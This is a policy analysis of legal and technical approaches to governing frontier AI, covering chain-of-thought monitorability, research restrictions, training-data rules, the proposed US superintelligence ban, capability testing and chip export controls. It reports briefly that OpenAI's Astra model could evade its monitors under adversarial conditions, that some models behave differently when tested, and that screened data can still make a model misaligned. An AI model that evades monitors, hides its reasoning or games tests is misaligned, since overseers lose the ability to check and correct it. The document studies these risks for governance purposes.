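The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, recommends two norms. Developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and should prefer architectures that need written reasoning until researchers have an equally good way of looking inside a model. Both norms begin with "all else equal", and the brief says other considerations may override them.

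Companies soon had a commercial reason to depart from those norms. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable and could complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers told it to, although it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

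OpenAI released Astra anyway. Davies and Bearman infer that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call what a company gives up to preserve it the "monitorability tax", and think the size of the tax determines whether a voluntary agreement is enough or companies need a law or a treaty. If looping saves 50 to 90% of the compute, a company that gives it up needs two to ten times as much compute for the same performance. Few companies would accept that for long while a competitor kept using looping.

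#### How a regulator could tell

Someone who only uses the finished model cannot see whether its developer penalised bad thoughts. The evidence is in the reward code and the training records. Architecture is easier to describe in a rule than these penalties are. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to report externally verified information about how much reasoning their architectures let models do outside the text they write. It suggests using opaque serial depth, a Google DeepMind measure that the layer count above approximates.

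A legal depth limit of 150 layers in the simplified count would forbid the looped model with a depth of 280, but it would also forbid an ordinary Transformer with 160 layers, whose reasoning may be readable. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a ban on looping would protect less than its supporters hope.

Regulators could instead measure the text itself. Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose five things:

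- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and the relevant details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how well it reflects the computation the model actually performed
- what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better the monitor does with the text than with the model's actions alone

Their audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of this but not all of it. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders cannot reliably compare the results.

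These measures suit disclosure better than a minimum standard. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers scores for how legible the text is and how much of the relevant reasoning it contains, but advises developers not to train models to improve them. A law that required a score of 3 out of 4 would push companies to train for the score, which would make the text more pleasant to read but might stop it from reflecting what the model was doing.

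#### What a ban would catch

Developers have legitimate reasons to train the chain of thought directly. They may want to shorten it to save money, keep offensive content out of it, or reward valid steps as well as correct answers. Korbak and colleagues think that rewarding good reasoning might make models considerably safer, and they warn that a firm commitment to protect today's chains of thought could rule this out. They would let a developer accept a small loss of readability in return for a large improvement in behaviour, which a flat ban on training the chain of thought would not allow.

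Training can also make a chain of thought less readable by accident. Software meant to grade only the answer may also receive the chain of thought, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause. A ban on deliberately penalising thoughts would not cover these cases, and a ban on any loss of readability would punish developers for effects they did not intend and may not have noticed. A duty to test for such losses and report them would cover both deliberate and accidental cases without requiring anyone to prove intent.

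*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise them. Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture would help protect that ability with only modest drawbacks, and would still be useful if researchers later decided that some training on the chain of thought was worthwhile.

### Restricting research on more efficient training

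MIRI's draft agreement pairs its compute ceiling with a ban on research that would let developers do more with the compute they are still allowed. Scher and colleagues would keep such restrictions as narrow as possible, but the list of covered research is long. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict:

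- better methods for creating frontier models, if they improve capability or efficiency
- methods for training across scattered or consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips

The "methods" include architectures, training algorithms, and ways of selecting or generating data. The definition excludes prompting because prompting does not change a model's parameters, so a company could keep improving the instructions it gives to existing models.

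Under the draft, an international agency would divide the restricted research into two classes. Researchers could continue "controlled" work if the authorities could monitor it, while "banned" work would be illegal to carry out, fund, teach or publish. The agency would set the line between the two, and its director could move it in an emergency under the same 30-day rule as the compute limits.

Research is much harder to detect than a data centre. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations likely to break the rules. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The approved list of methods for medium-sized training runs is a second check, because an unfamiliar algorithm in the submitted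 code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Both checks have weakened since MIRI described them. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and an inspector cannot interview an AI agent's former colleagues or track its employment. A small group with many agents could do work that once needed a large team. Inspectors would then depend more on knowing what each data centre was running.

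The clause would also cover much ordinary science. A hospital's research group that found a cheaper way to train a model on medical scans might have to keep it secret if the method also worked for language models. Better ways of selecting training data also raise efficiency, even when researchers develop them to remove harmful material. A university could break the law by teaching a banned method. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but a training method developed for cars may work just as well for other kinds of AI.

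In the United States, a ban on publication would face a constitutional challenge. The annotated treaty cites the 1979 case *United States v. The Progressive*, in which the government tried to stop publication of the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban violates free speech. Nuclear secrecy is also easier to justify than secrecy about AI, because most nuclear research has few civilian uses outside a regulated industry, while a better training algorithm helps almost everyone who uses machine learning.

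This is the most intrusive of the three technique proposals, and its value depends on the compute ceiling, because without one companies can make up for slower algorithms with more chips. A government needs something like this clause to make a ceiling last for decades, but could probably do without it for a pause of two or three years.

### Data rules in force

#### The EU's ban on face scraping

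Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping is untargeted when the system collects as many faces as it can without looking for particular people, so searching the internet for photographs of one missing child would not count. The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher.

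The ban is narrower than a general rule on training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, it does not cover a company that collects faces to train a generator of images of fictitious people, because the generator is not used to recognise real people. The company must still follow data protection law. A regulator can therefore identify a violation mainly by the database's purpose, and also by how the images were collected. The ban would apply to an academic who scraped millions of faces to build a recognition database for research, unless the project fell under the Act's separate exemption for scientific research.

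#### China's limits on unlawful content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to obtain training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. The EU's rules may not cover such models either.

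The country's cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into numbers in a technical document of February 2024. A developer should reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful. It should then check the whole collection in two ways:

| Check | Sample | Share that must pass |
|---|---|---|
| People read the material | At least 4,000 random items | 96% |
| Software screens it with keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of the data | 98% |

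The document lists 31 risks to check for, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and the violation of trade secrets. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators assess public chatbots before release, so developers have good reason to follow it.

Sampling works well for common content but is almost useless for rare content. With a sample of 4,000 items, a developer can estimate the unlawful share to within about 0.6 percentage points when 96% of the data is lawful. But if one document in a million explains how to make a virus spread more easily, the sample that people check would include such a document only about 0.4% of the time, while a collection of 20 billion documents would contain 20,000 of them. The rule also catches legitimate speech by design, because its list of unlawful content includes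 political criticism that would be legal in most democracies.

#### US orders to delete models

The United States has no comparable standard, but the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models along with the data used to build them. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app, agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent, and paid a $1.5 million penalty.

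Deletion takes away what the company gained from breaking the law, which a small fine may not do. The regulator needs to show that the company obtained the data wrongly and used it in a particular model, but it doesn't need to understand the training method. Good company records make this proof much easier.

A deletion order is harder to justify for a frontier model. Such a model can cost over $100 million in compute, and the wrongly obtained material might be a thousandth of its training data. Deletion would also harm customers who had built products on the model. The FTC could order the company to remove only the effect of that material, but nobody can yet do this reliably without training the model again. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, deleting its own copy achieves little. The threat of deletion is probably more useful than the order itself, because it gives developers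 a reason to check their data before they pay for training.

### Removing dangerous biology before training

The case for a rule on hazardous training data is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove safeguards that its developer added later. Removing them makes less dangerous knowledge available if the model never learned the hazardous material. No law yet requires developers to filter their data for this reason, though some do so voluntarily.

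In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some without. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then used a small language model to examine those documents more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

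The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. That is more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pre-training could withstand.

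That is a strong result for a cheap method, but the attack was cheap too. By the usual formula, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed could do this in under nine hours, for about $17 at the $2 hourly rent assumed earlier. Finding 300 million tokens of suitable text would be harder. A determined group could afford a much larger attempt, and the experiment cannot show how the models would respond to one.

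Filtering also failed when the researchers put dangerous information in the model's prompt, as a search tool might, because the model could use information it had not learned in training. This weakness matters more for an agent with internet access than for a chatbot on a laptop.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether the method would work for larger models. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Filtering was more effective on larger models. The largest, with about 1.8 billion parameters, did as badly on medicine as if they had been trained with a 7,000th of the compute. These models are still tiny by frontier standards, but the trend is encouraging.

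A filter can only remove what it detects. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A regulator that required filtering would therefore have to inspect the filter and also test the finished model, because passing the screening is weak evidence of safety. The rule would also remove text that has legitimate uses. Vaccine developers, for example, need text on how viruses evade the immune system, and no one can tell when the data is filtered who will later ask the model about it. One compromise would be to require filtering for models that anyone can download, but let companies offer unfiltered models to vetted laboratories.

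#### Controlled access to pathogen data

Filtering works only if attackers can't easily obtain what the developer removed. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, then trained the model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, which partly reversed the effect of the filtering. The model got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and gained a weak ability to identify mutations that help the coronavirus escape immunity, scoring 0.6 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

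*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes controlling the data instead, by sorting biological data into five levels. Most would stay open, but researchers would need approval to access the small part most useful for training a model on how changes to a virus affect its spread or severity. Health researchers already follow a similar procedure to access many databases of human genomes.

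Such controls would work mainly for data that laboratories have not yet published, because people around the world already have copies of the rest. They would slow some researchers down, particularly those at small institutions without staff to handle applications, and a delay could be harmful during an epidemic. But a regulator could identify restricted data by what an experiment measured, without judging anyone's training method. The controls would also apply to every developer who wanted the data, including those too small to reach any compute threshold.

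### Whether law would freeze the methods

Critics of technical rules argue that AI changes faster than legislation. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. For example, a 2025 law meant to keep AI reasoning readable that only banned penalising the chain of thought would have had no effect on the looped architecture reportedly used in Astra a year later. An outdated rule can also do harm if it forces developers to keep using a method after they have found a safer one.

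Lawmakers could instead require a result and let companies choose the method. US senators discussed such a "duty of care" in September 2026. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for evidence that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, but Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). A duty like this does not go out of date, but developers may not learn what it requires until a regulator or court has decided a case.

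Supporters of technical rules reply that a legislature can set the aim and let a standards body update the details. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* argues that regulators have to act early and adjust as conditions change, because it may be too late by the time anyone fully understands an AI system's effects. Standards bodies have a mixed record, though. China took about 20 months to go from its technical document to the national standard, and European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for standards under the AI Act. MIRI's director could act in a day, but a researcher's lawful project might then become a crime overnight.

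The objection is also much stronger against some of these rules than others. Knowledge of which viral traits are dangerous changes slowly, so a list of controlled pathogen data could last for years with modest revisions. Definitions of a long-term planning agent or a permitted training algorithm could be out of date within months. For readable reasoning, a standards body would have no agreed test to adopt. Kahn reports that in September Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Until that standard exists, legislators could require developers to give qualified outsiders access to their models' raw reasoning and architecture, which would also provide the evidence needed to write it.

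## Bans defined by what an AI system can do or is used for

Limits on compute, methods and data become less effective when developers find another way to get the same result. A law can avoid this problem by banning the result itself, whether that is a harmful use of AI or a dangerous ability. The bans in the EU's AI Act are mostly on uses. The superintelligence bill before the US Congress would ban abilities, which covers more of the danger but is much harder to enforce.

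### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025, including the untargeted scraping of facial images. Its clauses on manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition depend on what someone does with a system.

The manipulation clause covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It covers a system that imitates a relative's voice to get someone's savings, but not a shop's chatbot that flatters customers into buying a more expensive toaster, because the chatbot does no significant harm. The clause applies even if the company did not intend the manipulation, but a regulator still has to show what the victim would have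 done otherwise.

Social scoring is illegal when a score based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. A bank can therefore score borrowers on how they repaid earlier loans. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from facts such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse, which is illegal even if the agency uses the same software as the bank.

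The ban on emotion recognition is narrower still. It applies to workplaces and schools, exempts medical and safety uses, and covers only emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces and voices. Article 5 prohibits a call centre from using voice data to track anger in its employees, but not in its customers. The ban also doesn't cover software that looks for signs of frustration in employees' emails, because email text is not biometric data.

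The maximum fine is the same as for face scraping, €35 million or 7% of global turnover.

The 2026 amendments added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, people who use a system for it, and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. The last of these is the closest Article 5 comes to regulating what a system can do. A company can still sell an image generator capable of undressing someone in a photograph, but only with safeguards. A regulator can check the safeguards by sending the system a few hundred requests, though the result means little for an open-weight model once a user has removed its safeguards.

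The other bans in Article 5 leave the ability itself legal. Many general-purpose models can describe a face as angry, but the law is broken only when an employer uses one to read the emotions of staff. Because the Act generally excludes research and testing before a market launch, a company could train and test an extraordinarily persuasive model, then decide never to use or sell it, without breaching Article 5.

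Bans on particular uses of AI suit harms that require a person to do something wrong, because the authorities can then look for a victim, a user and a record of what happened. They work poorly for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody had chosen to use the agents for a break-in.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that "we will only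 encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

#### What counts as superintelligence

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

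The sponsors had announced a broader version three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that only match people and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a much stricter definition of superintelligence from a petition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. S. 2604, a 2025 defence bill in the U.S. Congress, uses nearly the same words as Sanders and Casar to define artificial *general* intelligence, which most people consider a lower level.

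| Text | Compared with people | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds them, or could after easy changes | A broad range of domains or tasks |
| Bill as introduced, 23 September | Exceeds them | Most domains or tasks |
| Future of Life Institute petition | Significantly outperforms all of them | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| S. 2604, on general intelligence | Has the potential to match or exceed them | Most cognitive tasks |

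#### Precursor characteristics

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and one is enough. They include the capacity to:

- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
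- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. This ban matters far more in practice than the ban on superintelligence. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, argues that no current model meets the definition of superintelligence, so the bill bans "a destination rather than a product". Reason replies, in effect, that current models already have the precursors. The sponsors themselves said when introducing the bill that AI models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

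Reason has the stronger argument about the wording. A court might read "automate" to mean automating all AI research, which would exempt today's models for a while, but it is hard to read "deceive humans" as narrowly. Any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie when a novelist asks for one, and a poker program that bluffs deceives its opponents. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. A law with that aim would need to specify how well, how often and under what conditions a system must show a trait to be covered.

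#### The pause, plans and approvals

The pause on advanced AI would start immediately. The sponsors still use compute to define "advanced". Their section-by-section summary, which Stan cites, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's. The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Senators who oppose AI could therefore prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's leaders, and a president who wanted to end it would have a reason to hire quickly and write minimal rules.

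After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would submit a plan before development and get final approval before public deployment. In the plan, a developer can state the compute, data and methods it intends to use, but it can only predict the model's abilities. Officials can test the model by the time of final approval, but the company may have already used it internally for months. The bill relies on the precursor ban to cover the period before approval. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it.

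#### Penalties

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. In a release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the sponsors compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. They could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

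The prison terms apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who approves a large training run knows that the model might be good at hacking, and no test beforehand can rule that out. A prosecutor could call that reckless, so a cautious executive might refuse to approve any large run. Some of the bill's supporters would be content with that result, but a ceiling on compute would achieve it more openly and let the executive know the limit.

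Severe penalties also make vague wording harder to defend in court. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime presented "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not apply the phrase predictably. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence looks open to the same challenge. A court could strike that phrase and keep the listed traits.

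Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar himself now talks of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks could attract Republicans. The narrower bill would drop the traits with the largest number of harmless examples, but its drafters would still have to define recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, the present bill uses the term once and never defines it.

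### Three systems that strain the definition

Ganglani points out that the best language models still fail at things a competent intern can do, but a model can meet the performance test despite such failures, because it has to beat experts at most tasks, not all. Whether it does depends on how someone counts the tasks. Suppose a regulator lists 100 tasks in 10 fields. Four fields, including mathematics and programming, are easy to split into tasks and supply 15 each, while the other six supply 40 in total. A model that beats experts at everything in those four fields and nothing elsewhere wins 60% of the tasks but only 40% of the fields. It would count as superintelligent if "most tasks" is enough, but it would be legal under the definition in the sponsors' press release, which mentions only "most domains".

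The choice of which humans to compare a model with matters even more, and the sponsors' summaries refer only to "human" performance. Today's leading models arguably pass the performance test already if the standard is the average adult, who cannot translate Finnish, diagnose a rash or prove a theorem. They may be some way off if they have to beat the best specialist in each field.

A narrow system such as a chess program, though far better than any person at chess, passes neither test, as the sponsors clearly intend. Ganglani says a narrow model that can design a pathogen would arguably pass the catastrophe test. That seems doubtful if the test requires a system to plan *and carry out* humanity's destruction, because a person would still have to make the pathogen and release it. Such a model better fits the looser wording in the sponsors' press release, "sufficient capabilities to destroy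 or disempower humanity". The precursor ban would probably cover the model either way, since it helps with weapons design. That ban would also cover a model for designing vaccines if the same knowledge of viruses helped an attacker.

The hardest system to classify is one that becomes dangerous only when someone adds tools. A model that can describe a cyberattack in text cannot carry one out until a user gives it a command line and an internet connection. If the regulator tests the model alone, the model is legal, and a customer who connects it to tools may unknowingly become the developer of a banned system. Testing it with every tool anyone might build would make its maker liable for what other people build. A legal model could even become illegal to possess from one day to the next because someone else published a better program for running agents.

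The sponsors' first summary addressed this with the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", but their September release omitted it. A rule using that phrase would need to define "easily" with a number. A regulator might test each model with the best tools available on a given date and allow for further changes up to a fixed cost, say $100,000. Developers could run this test themselves, and it would catch most of what an ordinary criminal could do with a model, though not what a government could do with a stolen copy.

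### Judging an ability before it exists

A developer subject to a capability ban may find out whether a model is legal only by testing it after training, because scaling laws do not predict specific abilities. With a compute ceiling, the developer knows before training whether the run is legal.

Even a finished model is hard to clear. One success proves that a model can do something, while failures prove only that it did not do it this time. If a model fails at *n* independent attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about:

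**highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

A model that has failed a task 300 times might still succeed 1% of the time. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 10 successes. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes that the testers used the best available prompts and tools and that the model performed as well as it could. A ban on having a capability at all would therefore require developers to prove its absence, which testing cannot do. Developers could comply with a ban on exceeding a stated score under stated conditions, though such a ban would be less ambitious.

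Defenders of capability bans reply, among other things, that developers can forecast a model's abilities from smaller models. Developers train a series of small models with the same method, test each one, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But the report also described a task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

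Forecasts are least reliable for long tasks, which are the ones that matter most here. If a cyberattack takes 50 steps and the model has to get every one right, its chance of success is its success rate on a single step multiplied by itself 50 times:

| Success on each step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

Tests of the whole attack alone would show almost no success and then a sudden leap. Testers who know the steps can avoid some of these surprises by measuring each one, because they would see steady improvement and could predict the leap fairly well. Forecasts from small models still fail when the developer changes its method halfway, for example by adding much more reinforcement learning.

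Another reply is to test the model during training and stop before it reaches the forbidden level. The stopping point has to leave room for growth between tests and for error in the tests themselves. If the law forbids a score of 80, scores rise by up to 5 points between tests, and a test can be wrong by 3 points, the developer should stop at:

80 − 5 − 3 = 72

Testing snapshots of a model during training turns a ban on a result into a procedure that a company can follow and an inspector can check. It works less well for abilities that appear only after post-training or with added tools. To detect those, testers would have to give each snapshot some quick extra training and tools before scoring it, which is expensive and can itself be dangerous.

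The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also notes that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. If companies can recognise that point themselves, it is harder for them to argue that a law cannot. But a company can revise its own threshold if it is badly drawn, and misjudging a voluntary threshold does not carry a prison sentence.

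Lawmakers could also develop ways to measure what AI systems can do before deciding on a ban. S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would set up a federal testing programme to help judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human control, and to develop options for preventing either outcome. This order makes more sense if there are several years to spare. Scher and colleagues assume that there may not be, so their draft agreement relies mainly on its compute limit.

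### What chemical weapons law suggests

Drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, posed a similar problem because many chemicals that can kill also have ordinary uses, and chemists keep inventing new ones. The convention therefore combines a ban based on purpose with lists of specific chemicals.

The ban covers any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The ban does not go out of date because it does not depend on a list of chemicals. Chlorine is not listed because people need it to treat water and make plastics, but using it as a weapon is illegal. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not listed either. Member states added that family of chemicals in 2019, but using one to poison people was already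 illegal.

Governments and companies instead use the lists, called schedules, to determine which chemicals to declare, and inspectors use them to decide where to look. The last column below suggests how a legislature might sort AI abilities in the same way.

| Schedule | Example | Treatment | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few or no peaceful uses | Sarin | At most one tonne per country of all such chemicals, for research, medicine or protection | Evading shutdown |
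| 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declaration above 1 tonne a year, inspection above 10 | Carrying out AI research unaided |
| 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used to make plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 | Finding flaws in software |

The superintelligence bill also uses the word "precursor", but it treats every precursor roughly as the Convention treats sarin. It is stricter in one respect, because the Convention allows small amounts of sarin for research. Under rules modelled on the Convention, a system that could automate AI research would have to be declared and inspected, and only a few abilities with hardly any legitimate use would be illegal in themselves. Defensive laboratories could keep a few systems with those abilities under guard, much as governments keep small amounts of nerve agent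 to test gas masks. Officials could update the lists as they learned more, while a general ban on building AI to kill people or seize power stayed the same.

A ban on AI abilities would be harder to verify than the ban on chemical weapons. A laboratory can identify sarin from a sample, but an AI system's abilities vary with its prompts, its tools and the tester's skill, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The one-tonne limit has no equivalent for AI, since anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that member states had declared, over 70,000 tonnes, but nobody could confirm in the same way that every copy of a model had been deleted.

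Governments also gave up less by banning chemical weapons than they would by banning superintelligence. Most armies had come to see chemical weapons as having limited use, and much of the chemical industry supported the treaty because it did not interfere with its ordinary business. A superintelligence ban would forbid the abilities that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars to develop.

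The ban by purpose transfers worst to AI. It works for chemicals because the person who fills a shell with sarin means to hurt someone. The companies closest to superintelligence say they want to cure diseases, and most of their staff probably mean it, so a purpose test would let them continue. An AI treaty could use that test for deliberate misuse. But to prevent an accident by well-meaning developers, it would have to depend almost entirely on its lists, and therefore on measurements much less reliable than a chemist's.

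## Export controls on chips and models

The United States already limits who can train large models by controlling exports of the chips used for training. Sellers need an American licence to sell Nvidia's better chips to Chinese companies, and since November 2026 data centres abroad have needed a licence to rent those companies large numbers of the chips. No other legal restriction on training compute is as large. The chip controls have been in force for four years, so they are the best evidence of what happens when a government restricts an input to AI training. In June 2026 the government applied export law to finished models too, and Anthropic had to withdraw two models.

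### How the chip controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides who gets a licence. Whether a sale needs one depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and sometimes the intended use. BIS scores chips by their total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation**

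An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the main limit of 4,800. An H100, at 989 trillion, scores about 15,800.

The first rule, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it had both high processing power and very fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version of the A100 with the same processing speed but slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match the power of a restricted one.

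By late 2026, sending advanced chips to about 40 countries required an American licence, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A licence was also required to send them anywhere to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. American controls cover chips made abroad under "foreign direct product" rules, which apply to foreign goods made with American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so without these rules a buyer might avoid the controls by keeping the chips out of the United States.

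Other rules are meant to stop China from making equivalent chips itself. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* describes how the 2022 rule restricted supplies to certain Chinese chip factories and barred Americans from helping them, even from outside the United States. The controls also cover ASML's most advanced lithography machines. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the equipment controls to impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and for AI with military uses, according to its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*.

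### From the 2022 rule to the current ones

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chip-making equipment going to China |
| October 2023 | Density limit, more countries, and the test based on a buyer's parent company |
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chip-making equipment, including equipment made abroad |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide and for some model weights |
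| April 2025 | A halt to sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, which the government reversed three months later |
| May 2025 | An announcement that the government would not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for sales of the stronger H200 to China |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule |

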